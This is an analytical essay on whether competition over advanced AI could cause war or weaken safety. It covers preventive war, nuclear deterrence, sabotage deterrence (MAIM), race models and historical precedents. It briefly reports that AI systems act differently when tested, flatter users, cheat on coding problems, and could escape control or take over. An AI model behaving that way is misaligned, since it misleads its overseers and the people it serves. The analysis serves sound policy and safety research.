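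The declining state may also fear for its survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls it "trampling" when a country with overwhelming AI uses it to threaten another country's existence. Suppose defeat, now or later, would bring the declining state an extra harm *h* in every period. War now is then worth 5 − 10*c* − 5*h*, because the state has an even chance of losing, and peace is worth at most 1 − 9*h*. The state therefore fights if *c* is below 0.4 + 0.4*h*. If it values its survival at twenty times the disputed benefit (*h* = 20), it will fight any war with a cost below 8.4, which includes the nuclear war in the table.

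Much therefore depends on whether a state that fell behind in AI would keep a nuclear deterrent. If it did, its rival could not safely invade, and it would have much less reason to fear being trampled. In a 2025 collection that Perry World House commissioned with RAND, Fearon argues that AGI, in which he includes superintelligence, would not undo nuclear deterrence.

To escape retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed virtually all of its opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at about the same time, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The defence would have to stop both hypersonic missiles that change course at random and are surrounded by decoys, and bombs smuggled in by boat. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a minuscule economy,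 but Fearon thinks its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by anyone.

The more steps a first strike needs, the less likely it is to succeed. If it needed 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the whole strike would succeed about 37% of the time. AI that cut each step's failure rate tenfold would raise this to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of losing cities. In a real strike, some steps would have backups and some failures would happen together, so the true chance of success could be much higher or lower, and Fearon argues that the attacker could not know it.

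Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are less confident. They say advanced AI might produce sensors that reveal submarines, a way to find every mobile launcher, and a working missile shield. Fearon replies that defenders have many countermeasures, several of them cheap. Defenders can cut command systems off from outside networks, send orders with random codes printed on paper, or move missile submarines into lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces cannot go.

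Fearon's argument is strong against a lasting escape from nuclear retaliation but weaker against a temporary one, because defenders need time to notice a new danger and respond, and navies plan their fleets decades ahead. He accepts that AGI could weaken existing deterrents for a while, that restoring them could be dangerous, and that fear of a first strike could make a crisis worse. A short period of weakness might be enough to set off Powell's mechanism.

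Nuclear weapons also protect some interests better than others. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of escalation. A weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. Fearon thinks AGI could still help a state seize territory that matters less to its opponent, or help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan.

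### Whether leaders would attack over AI

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) applied the theory of preventive war to AGI. They worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

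Although the state with the monopoly is ahead, it expects to lose its advantage as others catch up, so in Powell's terms it is the declining state. Suppose it would win a war today with probability 0.9 and expects an even balance from the next period on. War is worth 9 − 10*c* and waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so it attacks if *c* is below 0.35, which is close to the 0.4 in the first example. The important difference is probably how much the attacker would lose. AGI might let its owner attack with few losses, whereas a state that was behind would have to fight a stronger opponent with ordinary weapons. If both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons, the losses are very high in either case, which fits the low overall probability.

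According to Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, the revised version names four factors that affect the risk: the kind of shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. The risk is highest if leaders expect that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to adopt it will stay ahead.

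The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two mechanisms to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before one state develops it, mainly because of the commitment problem. The post and the RAND paper could both be using the theory correctly because, as the examples show, the same formula gives war or peace depending on how sudden the shift is, how much the loser keeps and how much damage the fighting does. Nobody has measured any of these for AGI.

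Rendall and colleagues give practical reasons to doubt that a state would go to war over a rival's AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from doing something that looks harmless. But the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

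The prospect of a rival gaining nuclear strength has tempted people to consider attacking first. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States carried out neither attack.

### What leaders believe

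Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who also wrote for the Perry World House collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than the facts. A state that wrongly thinks its rival is about to escape nuclear retaliation has the same reason to attack as one that is right. In Mueller's account, war over AI requires that AI first give leaders a motive to attack and that deterrence then fail. He expects deterrence to hold in most cases, because leaders rarely take large risks knowingly and the harm from a major war is obvious.

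To add beliefs to the worked example, suppose the declining state thinks there is a probability *b* that its rival's AI will leave it with nothing, and that otherwise the two will go on sharing the benefits equally. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 4.5 × (1 − *b*). The state attacks if *b* is above one third when war has a cost of 0.1, but only if *b* is above 78% when the cost is 0.3. So beliefs can decide between war and peace when the cost of war is low, but they matter less as it rises.

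*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) provides some evidence for Mueller's view. It describes exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to an imagined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to have it an advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. The exercises support the link between beliefs and advice, but they don't show whether a real president would follow that advice.

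Mueller's argument also has a limit, because beliefs depend partly on facts. A government that knows its submarines are safe and has tested its command systems against intrusion has less reason to panic at claims about superintelligence. The steps Fearon recommends to protect a deterrent would therefore also reduce a threatened government's fear, provided that it trusts those steps.

Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military. He admits that the American government has little control over this, since companies have strong incentives to make large claims to attract investment. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Persuading leaders that AGI will be enormously powerful may make preventive attacks more likely, but keeping leaders uninformed has obvious dangers too.

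Beliefs can also make an attack less likely. China's leaders might expect to copy American advances and put them to better use, which would give them reason to spy on American laboratories but little reason to damage them. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

### The ambiguous years before AGI

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when governments will be unsure what their rivals' AI can do and how those rivals intend to use it. This uncertainty worsens the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe. The dilemma is sharper with AI because much of developers' progress is hidden in their code and data. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet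 Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

She concludes that faster development could be safer if rivals could monitor it, for example through published test results and estimates of how much computing power each project uses. Once AGI existed, it could also help prevent crises. Two governments might each simulate a planned blockade, compare the results, and discover that one of them would see the blockade as an act of war.

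This argument's main weakness is that it addresses only one of the two causes of war in Fearon's 1995 paper. Better information helps if states fight because they misjudge each other, but in the worked example both states know everything that matters and still fight. A faster shift in power makes the commitment problem worse, as the comparison between ten steps and two steps shows. Openness might even help a declining state see the shift coming in time to attack. Kreps's proposal works better if several countries gain from AGI at about the same pace, and she does want governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon.

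The proposal to use AGI for forecasting also depends on accurate predictions. Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could reliably predict wars between great powers, because each crisis is different and there is almost no data to test the predictions on. Governments could not easily tell a good simulation from a misleading one. Kreps herself acknowledges that a state could be at a disadvantage if it revealed its progress while its rival hid its own.

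Uncertainty can also discourage an attack, because a government that doubts whether AGI will matter, or whether its rival is close to building it, has little reason to start a war over it. Speed has other drawbacks too. In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition leads developers to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument is much more persuasive for crises that grow out of misunderstanding, such as a government mistaking a commercial training run for a weapons programme, than for a deliberate preventive war.

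### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use the threat of attack to prevent a dangerous shift in power. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state bid aggressively to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks that spoiled training runs and escalate to physical attacks on data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt.

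Rivals would have reason to act against an AI project because it would threaten their survival if it succeeded and endanger everyone if it lost control of its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that the threat of sabotage already acts as a deterrent. They recommend that states keep this deterrence stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

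MAIM would avoid the commitment problem because no state would become strong enough to break its promises. But the threat of sabotage has to be believable, which depends on how well sabotage works and how likely it is to start a larger war. Suppose sabotage succeeds half the time. Success keeps the balance even, which is worth 5 to the state that attacks, and failure leaves it with 1. Leaving aside the risk of war, sabotage is then worth 3 on average, while doing nothing is worth 1. If a nuclear war would mean a loss of 100, sabotage makes sense only if the chance of such a war is below 2%. If a successful attack delays the shift by only one period, the average gain is at most 0.45, so the chance must be below 0.45%.

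Whether sabotage would work well enough is disputed. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. Mueller observes that the American AI industry is large and varied, so crippling it from the air would take a major attack, which the American nuclear arsenal does much to deter. A small covert attack would be safer for the attacker but probably do less damage.

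States would also find it harder to know when to act than they did in the Cold War. A nuclear attack would have been obvious, and retaliation would have followed. Under MAIM, states would have to strike first, against a project that may look like ordinary commercial work, and the two sides may not agree on the point at which a strike is due. The threat would not restrain both sides equally either. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own programme to destroy a better one. To deter it, the leading state would have to threaten something worse than retaliation in kind.

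*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a newsletter on the geopolitics of AGI, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, and rejects having rival powers police each other's AI through threats of attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against new AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead in the race.

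These proposals conflict with MAIM. The threat of sabotage can deter a bid for dominance only if data centres remain vulnerable, but the revised RAND paper recommends dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that an attack would be harder and achieve less. Which approach is safer depends on how frightened the rival is. Vulnerable data centres may tempt a mildly worried rival into an attack it would not otherwise have considered. But if the rival thinks its survival is at stake, hardened data centres may leave it to choose between surrender and a much larger war.

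### Restraint as reassurance

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might show that it would not trample other countries even if AI made this easy. They worry that rivals might start a war to prevent the United States from gaining such power if they believe it is possible, whether or not it is.

A promise by the United States not to abuse its future power may be hard to trust for two reasons. First, the promise has to hold in a future where the United States is far stronger than it is now, and penalties that seem large today might seem trivial then. Second, a new government may have different intentions, and even the same leaders may become more aggressive once they could dominate everyone else.

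Some of the usual ways of showing good faith do not work here. States often prove that they are serious by making a sacrifice that an insincere state would not make. But a state that planned to dominate its rivals would have even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war than a peaceful one would, so it would make the same sacrifice and wait for power to shift. A public promise is somewhat better, because breaking it damages a country's reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough, because American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to.

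A more promising method is for the United States to hand over something valuable that it would lose if it broke its word. In the worked example, a rising state that had promised an equal split would gain 0.5 per period by breaking the promise, or 5 in total, so a deposit worth less than 5 would not change its decision. If AI made the disputed benefits ten times as valuable, the deposit would have to be worth 50. Patell and Guest suggest using AI chips, which might also become more important as AI improved. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. The United States might try to recover the chips by force, but it would then have to attack two targets at once.

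The leading country could best reassure its rivals by making itself unable to trample on them, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help it do so. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably. Rivals would also need to verify that the country's known systems had these limits and that it had no secret systems. Even then, an AI limited to peaceful research might invent something with military uses or help build a successor without the limits.

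Patell and Guest also describe steps that the United States could take soon, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, or giving Congress more power over the decision to use force. The details would matter, since one earlier bill, the War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, might not have covered an attack by autonomous weapons that was over in a day. It applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Some steps could also backfire, because new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead rivals to think such weapons were close.

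None of these steps would reassure a rival that was certain the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it. Real governments are likely to be much less certain, so a small change in their beliefs could be enough to prevent an attack. In the example with beliefs, at a cost of 0.1, lowering a state's estimate of its chance of losing everything from 40% to 30% would stop it from attacking. The reassurance might not need to be permanent either, because a rival that expected to catch up in five years would need to trust American restraint only until then.

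## Why racing could weaken safety

Competition over AI could end in catastrophe even if no state attacks another. Developers who fear that a rival will overtake them may skip safety work to save time, and the winner may then lose control of its AI, meaning that people can no longer correct it or shut it down.

Developers cannot yet reliably align AI, which means giving it the goals they intend. Training rewards an AI's behaviour without revealing the goals behind it, and Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can produce the same behaviour. The leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes act differently as a result. Even a superintelligence that wasn't hostile could be dangerous, because it might use up resources that people need. In a 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge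 by 2043. AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, so a developer in a hurry has a reason to neglect safety.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and *µ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so only the winner's precautions matter.

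A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When *µ* is large, capability matters much more than risk-taking, because dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score.

Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and suppose at first that neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose the same safety level, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*. Winning is worth *s* more than losing, so the team gains *εs*. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail, which reduces its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The team stops lowering its safety when the gain equals the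 loss, at *s* = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With *n* teams, the same reasoning gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Now suppose the teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that level. The stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If each team also knows the other's capability, the stronger team knows its rival could reach a score of 0.5 by dropping all precautions, so it must cut its own safety to 0.3 to stay ahead. The chance of disaster rises to 70%. With enmity at 0.5, the weaker team would give up sooner, because it would get some benefit from its rival's success. The stronger team could then keep its safety at 0.6.

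Averaged over all possible capabilities, with *µ* still at 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous. More teams usually do too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

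In the model, the race is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. The teams cannot agree to slow down, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Information is more useful if rivals can make agreements, so this result does not necessarily contradict Kreps's argument that openness between rivals would make the years before AGI safer. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a model by Fudenberg and Koh shows that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

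The percentages in the table depend on the model's simple scoring rule and are not forecasts. There is some evidence that people behave as the model implies. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so attitudes to risk did not fully explain their behaviour. Governments and companies may behave differently.

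### When racing stops being the best choice

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less attention to risk. The model assumes that one of them will develop AGI first and receive a benefit *A*. The other receives a smaller benefit *B* from adopting the technology later. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which stands for dangers such as losing control of the AI. The countries have equal chances of being first if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*.

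For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 25%.

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 1 | Payoffs if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates | 7 for the faster country, 3 for the slower | 5 for the faster country, 1 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

When the cost is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up with 5 instead of 6. When the cost is 3, a country does best to keep to the baseline if it expects its rival to do the same. In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If *c* is greater, it is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding shared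 existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

Even in the coordination game, a country should accelerate if it expects its rival to do so, because in the model the full harm applies as soon as one country accelerates, and the second adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. In the example, if the second country's acceleration added more than 2 to the harm, holding back would be the better choice even against a rival certain to race.

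The report also covers countries that choose a pace once and keep to it through many rounds, with a probability *p* in each round that AGI does not arrive. If *C* is the interim return when both keep to the baseline, and *F* the return to a country that accelerates alone, restraint is stable when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

If the cost is 1 and there is a 90% chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, *C* must exceed *F* by only about 0.11. If that chance is 50%, *C* must exceed *F* by 1. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may be hard even earlier, since faster development often brings better products and more revenue, which would make *F* larger than *C*. If countries can change their pace, they can also keep each other to the baseline by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats, but only if each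 can detect what the other is doing.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, compares building superintelligence with not building it at all. If winning has value *W*, doom has value −*D* and a pause has value 0, a country whose rival pauses should also pause when the probability of doom is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it is equally bad. One commenter objected that leaders might value winning very highly, because superintelligence could save them from ageing and death.

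The amount of trust needed for restraint also varies with the assumed payoffs. In the RAND example with a cost of 3, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use payoffs of 10 each if both countries hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for a country that races alone and 0 for its rival. With those numbers, holding back is better if the rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, especially since a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. They accept that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

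### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the main assumption behind calls for the United States to race, that superintelligence could overwhelm any military, is also a reason not to race. If it could, a rival would have a motive for preventive war. The AI would also threaten its developers' own country if they lost control of it, and the few people who commanded it could use it against their fellow citizens, for instance in a coup.

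They argue that the same assumption makes loss of control more likely. If AI improved gradually, other countries would keep up or intervene, so a country could pull decisively ahead only if its AI improved extremely fast. Safety methods that worked on one generation of AI might then fail on the next, with little time to develop new ones. This step is plausible but not certain, and it would be weaker if a slower takeoff could also give a country a decisive advantage, as Kokotajlo once argued.

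If a rival can steal the project's results, it can keep pace, but preventing theft gives the rival more reason to attack. It might hold off if it still expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

A country might build superintelligence even if it knows the danger. In one example, the United States thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence. If it does not build one, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it regards any Chinese superintelligence as a total loss. Building carries a 10% chance of total loss, compared with 20% for holding back, so the United States builds. If an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, holding back would be the better choice.

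Rendall and colleagues add that the country that starts the race might lose it. To succeed, it must avoid war, finish first and keep control of its AI. If these had independent chances of 90%, 60% and 80%, it would succeed only 43% of the time. Officials might accept such odds. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that a government might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

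The least cautious developer may also decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. The real number of developers may be larger, since a 2020 survey found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

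### Signs of corner-cutting

The most direct evidence that competition weakens safety comes from companies rather than states. In the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that let them relax their safeguards if competitors did. Outside testers had a few days to a few weeks to examine new models, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months.

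More efficient testing could explain part of this change. Brundage doubts that it explains everything, because if it did, companies would have fixed more of the known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and users reported that widely available coding systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, cheated on programming problems. These faults are far less serious than a loss of control, and a company could have released faulty products even without competition. But they fit Brundage's account, and the policies show that the companies expected competitors to affect their standards.

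Information security may have suffered too. RAND researchers judged that the leading companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers, although the companies expected to build extremely capable AI within months or years. Brundage proposes common safety and security standards, with independent checks and incentives to take part. A company could then spend time on safety without losing ground to competitors that did not.

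### What a lead could buy

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner accepts that a close race would be extremely dangerous, and concludes that the United States should get far ahead. It could then give up part of its lead by delaying for perhaps six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or by using much of its computing power for alignment research. A six-month delay would leave it 18 months ahead if it had a two-year lead, but four months behind if its lead were only two months.

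He considers a treaty between equals unrealistic, because a few months' lead might be decisive and either side could gain it by secretly restarting work. He would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. Under the deal, China would accept safety rules in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that others would not interfere in its affairs.

In other models, too, a leader can be more cautious. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines whether profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei urged in September 2026. In the strategy it analyses, the leading firm advances a chosen distance beyond what current safety research can handle, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The trailing firm never pauses. Similarly, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*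 (2026), a leader may pause from a position of strength, while a follower is tempted to cut corners. A large lead may therefore make the leader safer but its rival more reckless.

The case for racing also depends on who would likely win if the United States did not. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule permanently, because robot police and soldiers would never rebel and AI could search every citizen for signs of dissent. Katzke and Futerman reply that an American monopoly could also produce a dictator, as do Rendall and colleagues. This reply weakens the political case for racing, but someone who thinks elections and courts would make American leaders even slightly more restrained than their rivals still has a reason to care who wins.

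A less careful winner could also be more likely to lose control of its AI. Suppose a Chinese superintelligence would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and an American one a 10% chance without a race or 20% with one. If racing raised the American chance of finishing first from 20% to 70%, the overall chance of disaster would fall from 26% to 23%. But if China also became less careful in response, and its risk rose to 40%, the overall chance would be 26% again.

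Each side may make this calculation in its own favour. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap" that can arise when rivals invest different amounts in safety. A developer that considers itself the most careful has an extra reason to hurry.

Whether a sprint gives the leader more time for safety work depends on how its rival responds. Suppose that at an ordinary pace the United States would reach superintelligence in 10 years and China in 10 and a half. A sprint might cut the American time to 6 years. If China did not respond, the United States could pause just short of superintelligence for four years to study its most advanced models and still finish first. If China matched the sprint and needed only 6 and a half years, the American lead would still be six months, and both countries would have four fewer years to learn how to control AI. Theft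 could remove the lead altogether, as Aschenbrenner himself warns.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that racing might be justified if the opponent were certain to race. They think such certainty is implausible, and that each country can influence the other's choices through cooperation or deterrence. A government that disagreed on this point would have a much stronger case for racing.

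The value of the lost years depends on what drives progress in alignment research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that progress may depend mainly on more capable AI, because results from weaker systems may not apply to stronger ones and because advanced AI could do some of the research itself. In that case, slowing AI development would also slow alignment research, and four extra years with weak models might achieve less than one year with strong ones. If progress depends more on human understanding, long testing or new institutions, a lead of a few months cannot make up for the time lost by sprinting.

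A lead also helps only if the leading country uses it for safety. Aschenbrenner assumes that the United States would, but Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment. Leaders might keep going if early successes made them complacent, or if they feared that a rival was closer than it appeared.

Sharing safety research could help whichever side of the debate about racing is right, because no state benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite a Cold War precedent, in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably could also make a rival's AI more useful to its army.

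## What past shifts in technology and power show

Rivalry, new technology, economic growth and shifts in power have come in different orders at different times. The main historical evidence comes from the European conquests of 1500–1700, the industrial revolutions, the development of nuclear weapons, and a set of 16 contests between rising and established powers. The order is fairly clear in each of the first three cases, but the 16 contests have no common order.

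| Episode | What came first | What came later |
|---|---|---|
| European conquest | Ocean-going ships and competition between Portugal and Spain | Conquests by 1700, then faster world growth from about 1850 |
| Industrialisation of the United States and Germany | New machines and production methods | Rapid growth, then larger navies from the 1890s |
| Nuclear weapons | War with Germany and Japan | The bomb in 1945, then an American monopoly until 1949 |

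### Conquest before growth

Europeans had conquered much of the world about 150 years before world economic growth clearly rose, which Kokotajlo treats as a precedent for power shifting before growth. By 1700 Europeans controlled the oceans from forts and harbours along the coasts of Africa and Asia, and could push around many coastal kingdoms they did not rule. Kokotajlo thinks it was unclear in the year 1000 which culture would come to dominate the world, but that by 1700 it was fairly clear and people elsewhere could do little to change it.

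Christiano's slow takeoff would run 10 to 100 times as fast as the Industrial Revolution, which would shrink the 150 years to between 18 months and 15 years. Kokotajlo therefore expects upheavals comparable to the conquests before growth picks up, even if takeoff is slow.

Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized several major ports around the Indian Ocean within a few years. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo treats such men as precedents for an AI that starts with a modest advantage and builds on it. He adds that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

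Rivalry between European states probably hastened the conquests. Columbus first asked the king of Portugal for support. When the king turned him down, Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain backed him, according to the Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a Harvard collection of contests between rising and ruling powers. Without a rival to Portugal, Columbus might have waited much longer for a ship.

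However, Britain, France and the Netherlands later surpassed the early conquerors, Spain and Portugal, in economic and military strength, and Britain industrialised first. Non-European powers made conquests too. In the early sixteenth century the Ottoman Empire doubled its territory by taking over the Mamluk Empire, seized a third of Hungary and besieged Vienna. Someone watching in 1530 could reasonably have expected the Ottomans to become the leading power.

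Kokotajlo also points out that the conquests have no obvious counterpart to an AI that pursues its own goals. He suggests another possible reading, in which computers and the internet correspond to ships and navigation, and AI corresponds to the steam engine. The early shift in power would then have already happened, with the rise of the large technology companies, and AI would bring the growth that follows. The history fits both readings equally well, so it cannot show which stage AI has reached. There is also little evidence about world output before 1800, so the date when growth began to rise is uncertain.

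### Growth before military power

During the industrial revolutions, the United States and Germany built up their industry before their navies. American output passed Britain's in the early 1870s, but the US Navy was still small compared with the Royal Navy around 1900. American naval tonnage nearly tripled over the next ten years. In 1901 the British minister in charge of the navy recognised that the Americans could build a fleet as large as Britain's, and then a larger one, if they chose to pay for it. Germany's share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8% in 1860 to 14.8% in 1913, while Britain's fell from 19.9% to 13.6%. Germany began its naval race with Britain only in the 1890s, after much of this growth had taken place.

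Researchers disagree about how new technology makes one state richer than another. A common view is that a state rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whose work with Dafoe compared military AI to electricity, argues instead in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the states that rise are those that spread a general-purpose technology most widely through their economies. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of the book, compares the common view to a sprint and Ding's to a marathon.

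Ding examines three periods. For the first Industrial Revolution, Ding emphasises Britain's many skilled mechanics, who brought iron machinery into one trade after another, while supporters of the common view emphasise the country's dominance in cotton textiles and steam engines. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American firms adopted across many industries with the help of many ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan overtook the United States in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to become the largest economy. It never did, because, Ding argues, American businesses used computers more widely.

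The two accounts differ on when a country's advantage should appear. If it comes from leadership in new industries, it should appear early, while the inventor still has few competitors, but if it comes from wide use of a technology, it should appear decades later and in many industries at once. Ding's account implies that a country with the best AI laboratories could lose ground to one whose factories, hospitals and ministries made better use of slightly worse systems.

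Three cases are a small sample, and each has other possible explanations. The United States also had a larger population and more natural resources than Britain, and Japan suffered a financial crash in the early 1990s. Ding's theory is also about long-term economic leadership, and a state can be dangerous without it. Germany never overtook the United States, but by 1914 it produced twice as much steel as Britain. When a British blockade cut off nitrate imports, Germany's chemical industry could make explosives from nitrogen in the air. Leadership in these industries helped Germany fight a coalition of great powers for four years.

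Military power can also shift quickly without any new technology. When Hitler came to power in 1933, France and Britain together spent twice as much on defence as Germany. By 1937, Germany was spending twice as much as the two combined. German factories made 368 military aircraft in 1933 and 5,235 in 1938. Germany already had most of the industry it needed and decided to use it for war. A state with idle factories or computers could gain strength much faster than its economic growth rate would suggest.

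### War before the bomb

Wartime rivalry drove the development of nuclear weapons. The United States started the Manhattan Project during the Second World War because it feared that Nazi Germany was building a bomb. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Defense Department, describes the project as a pre-emptive race against these supposed German efforts. Without the war, no government would likely have spent about $2 billion on the bomb in the early 1940s, and no company could have expected to earn the money back.

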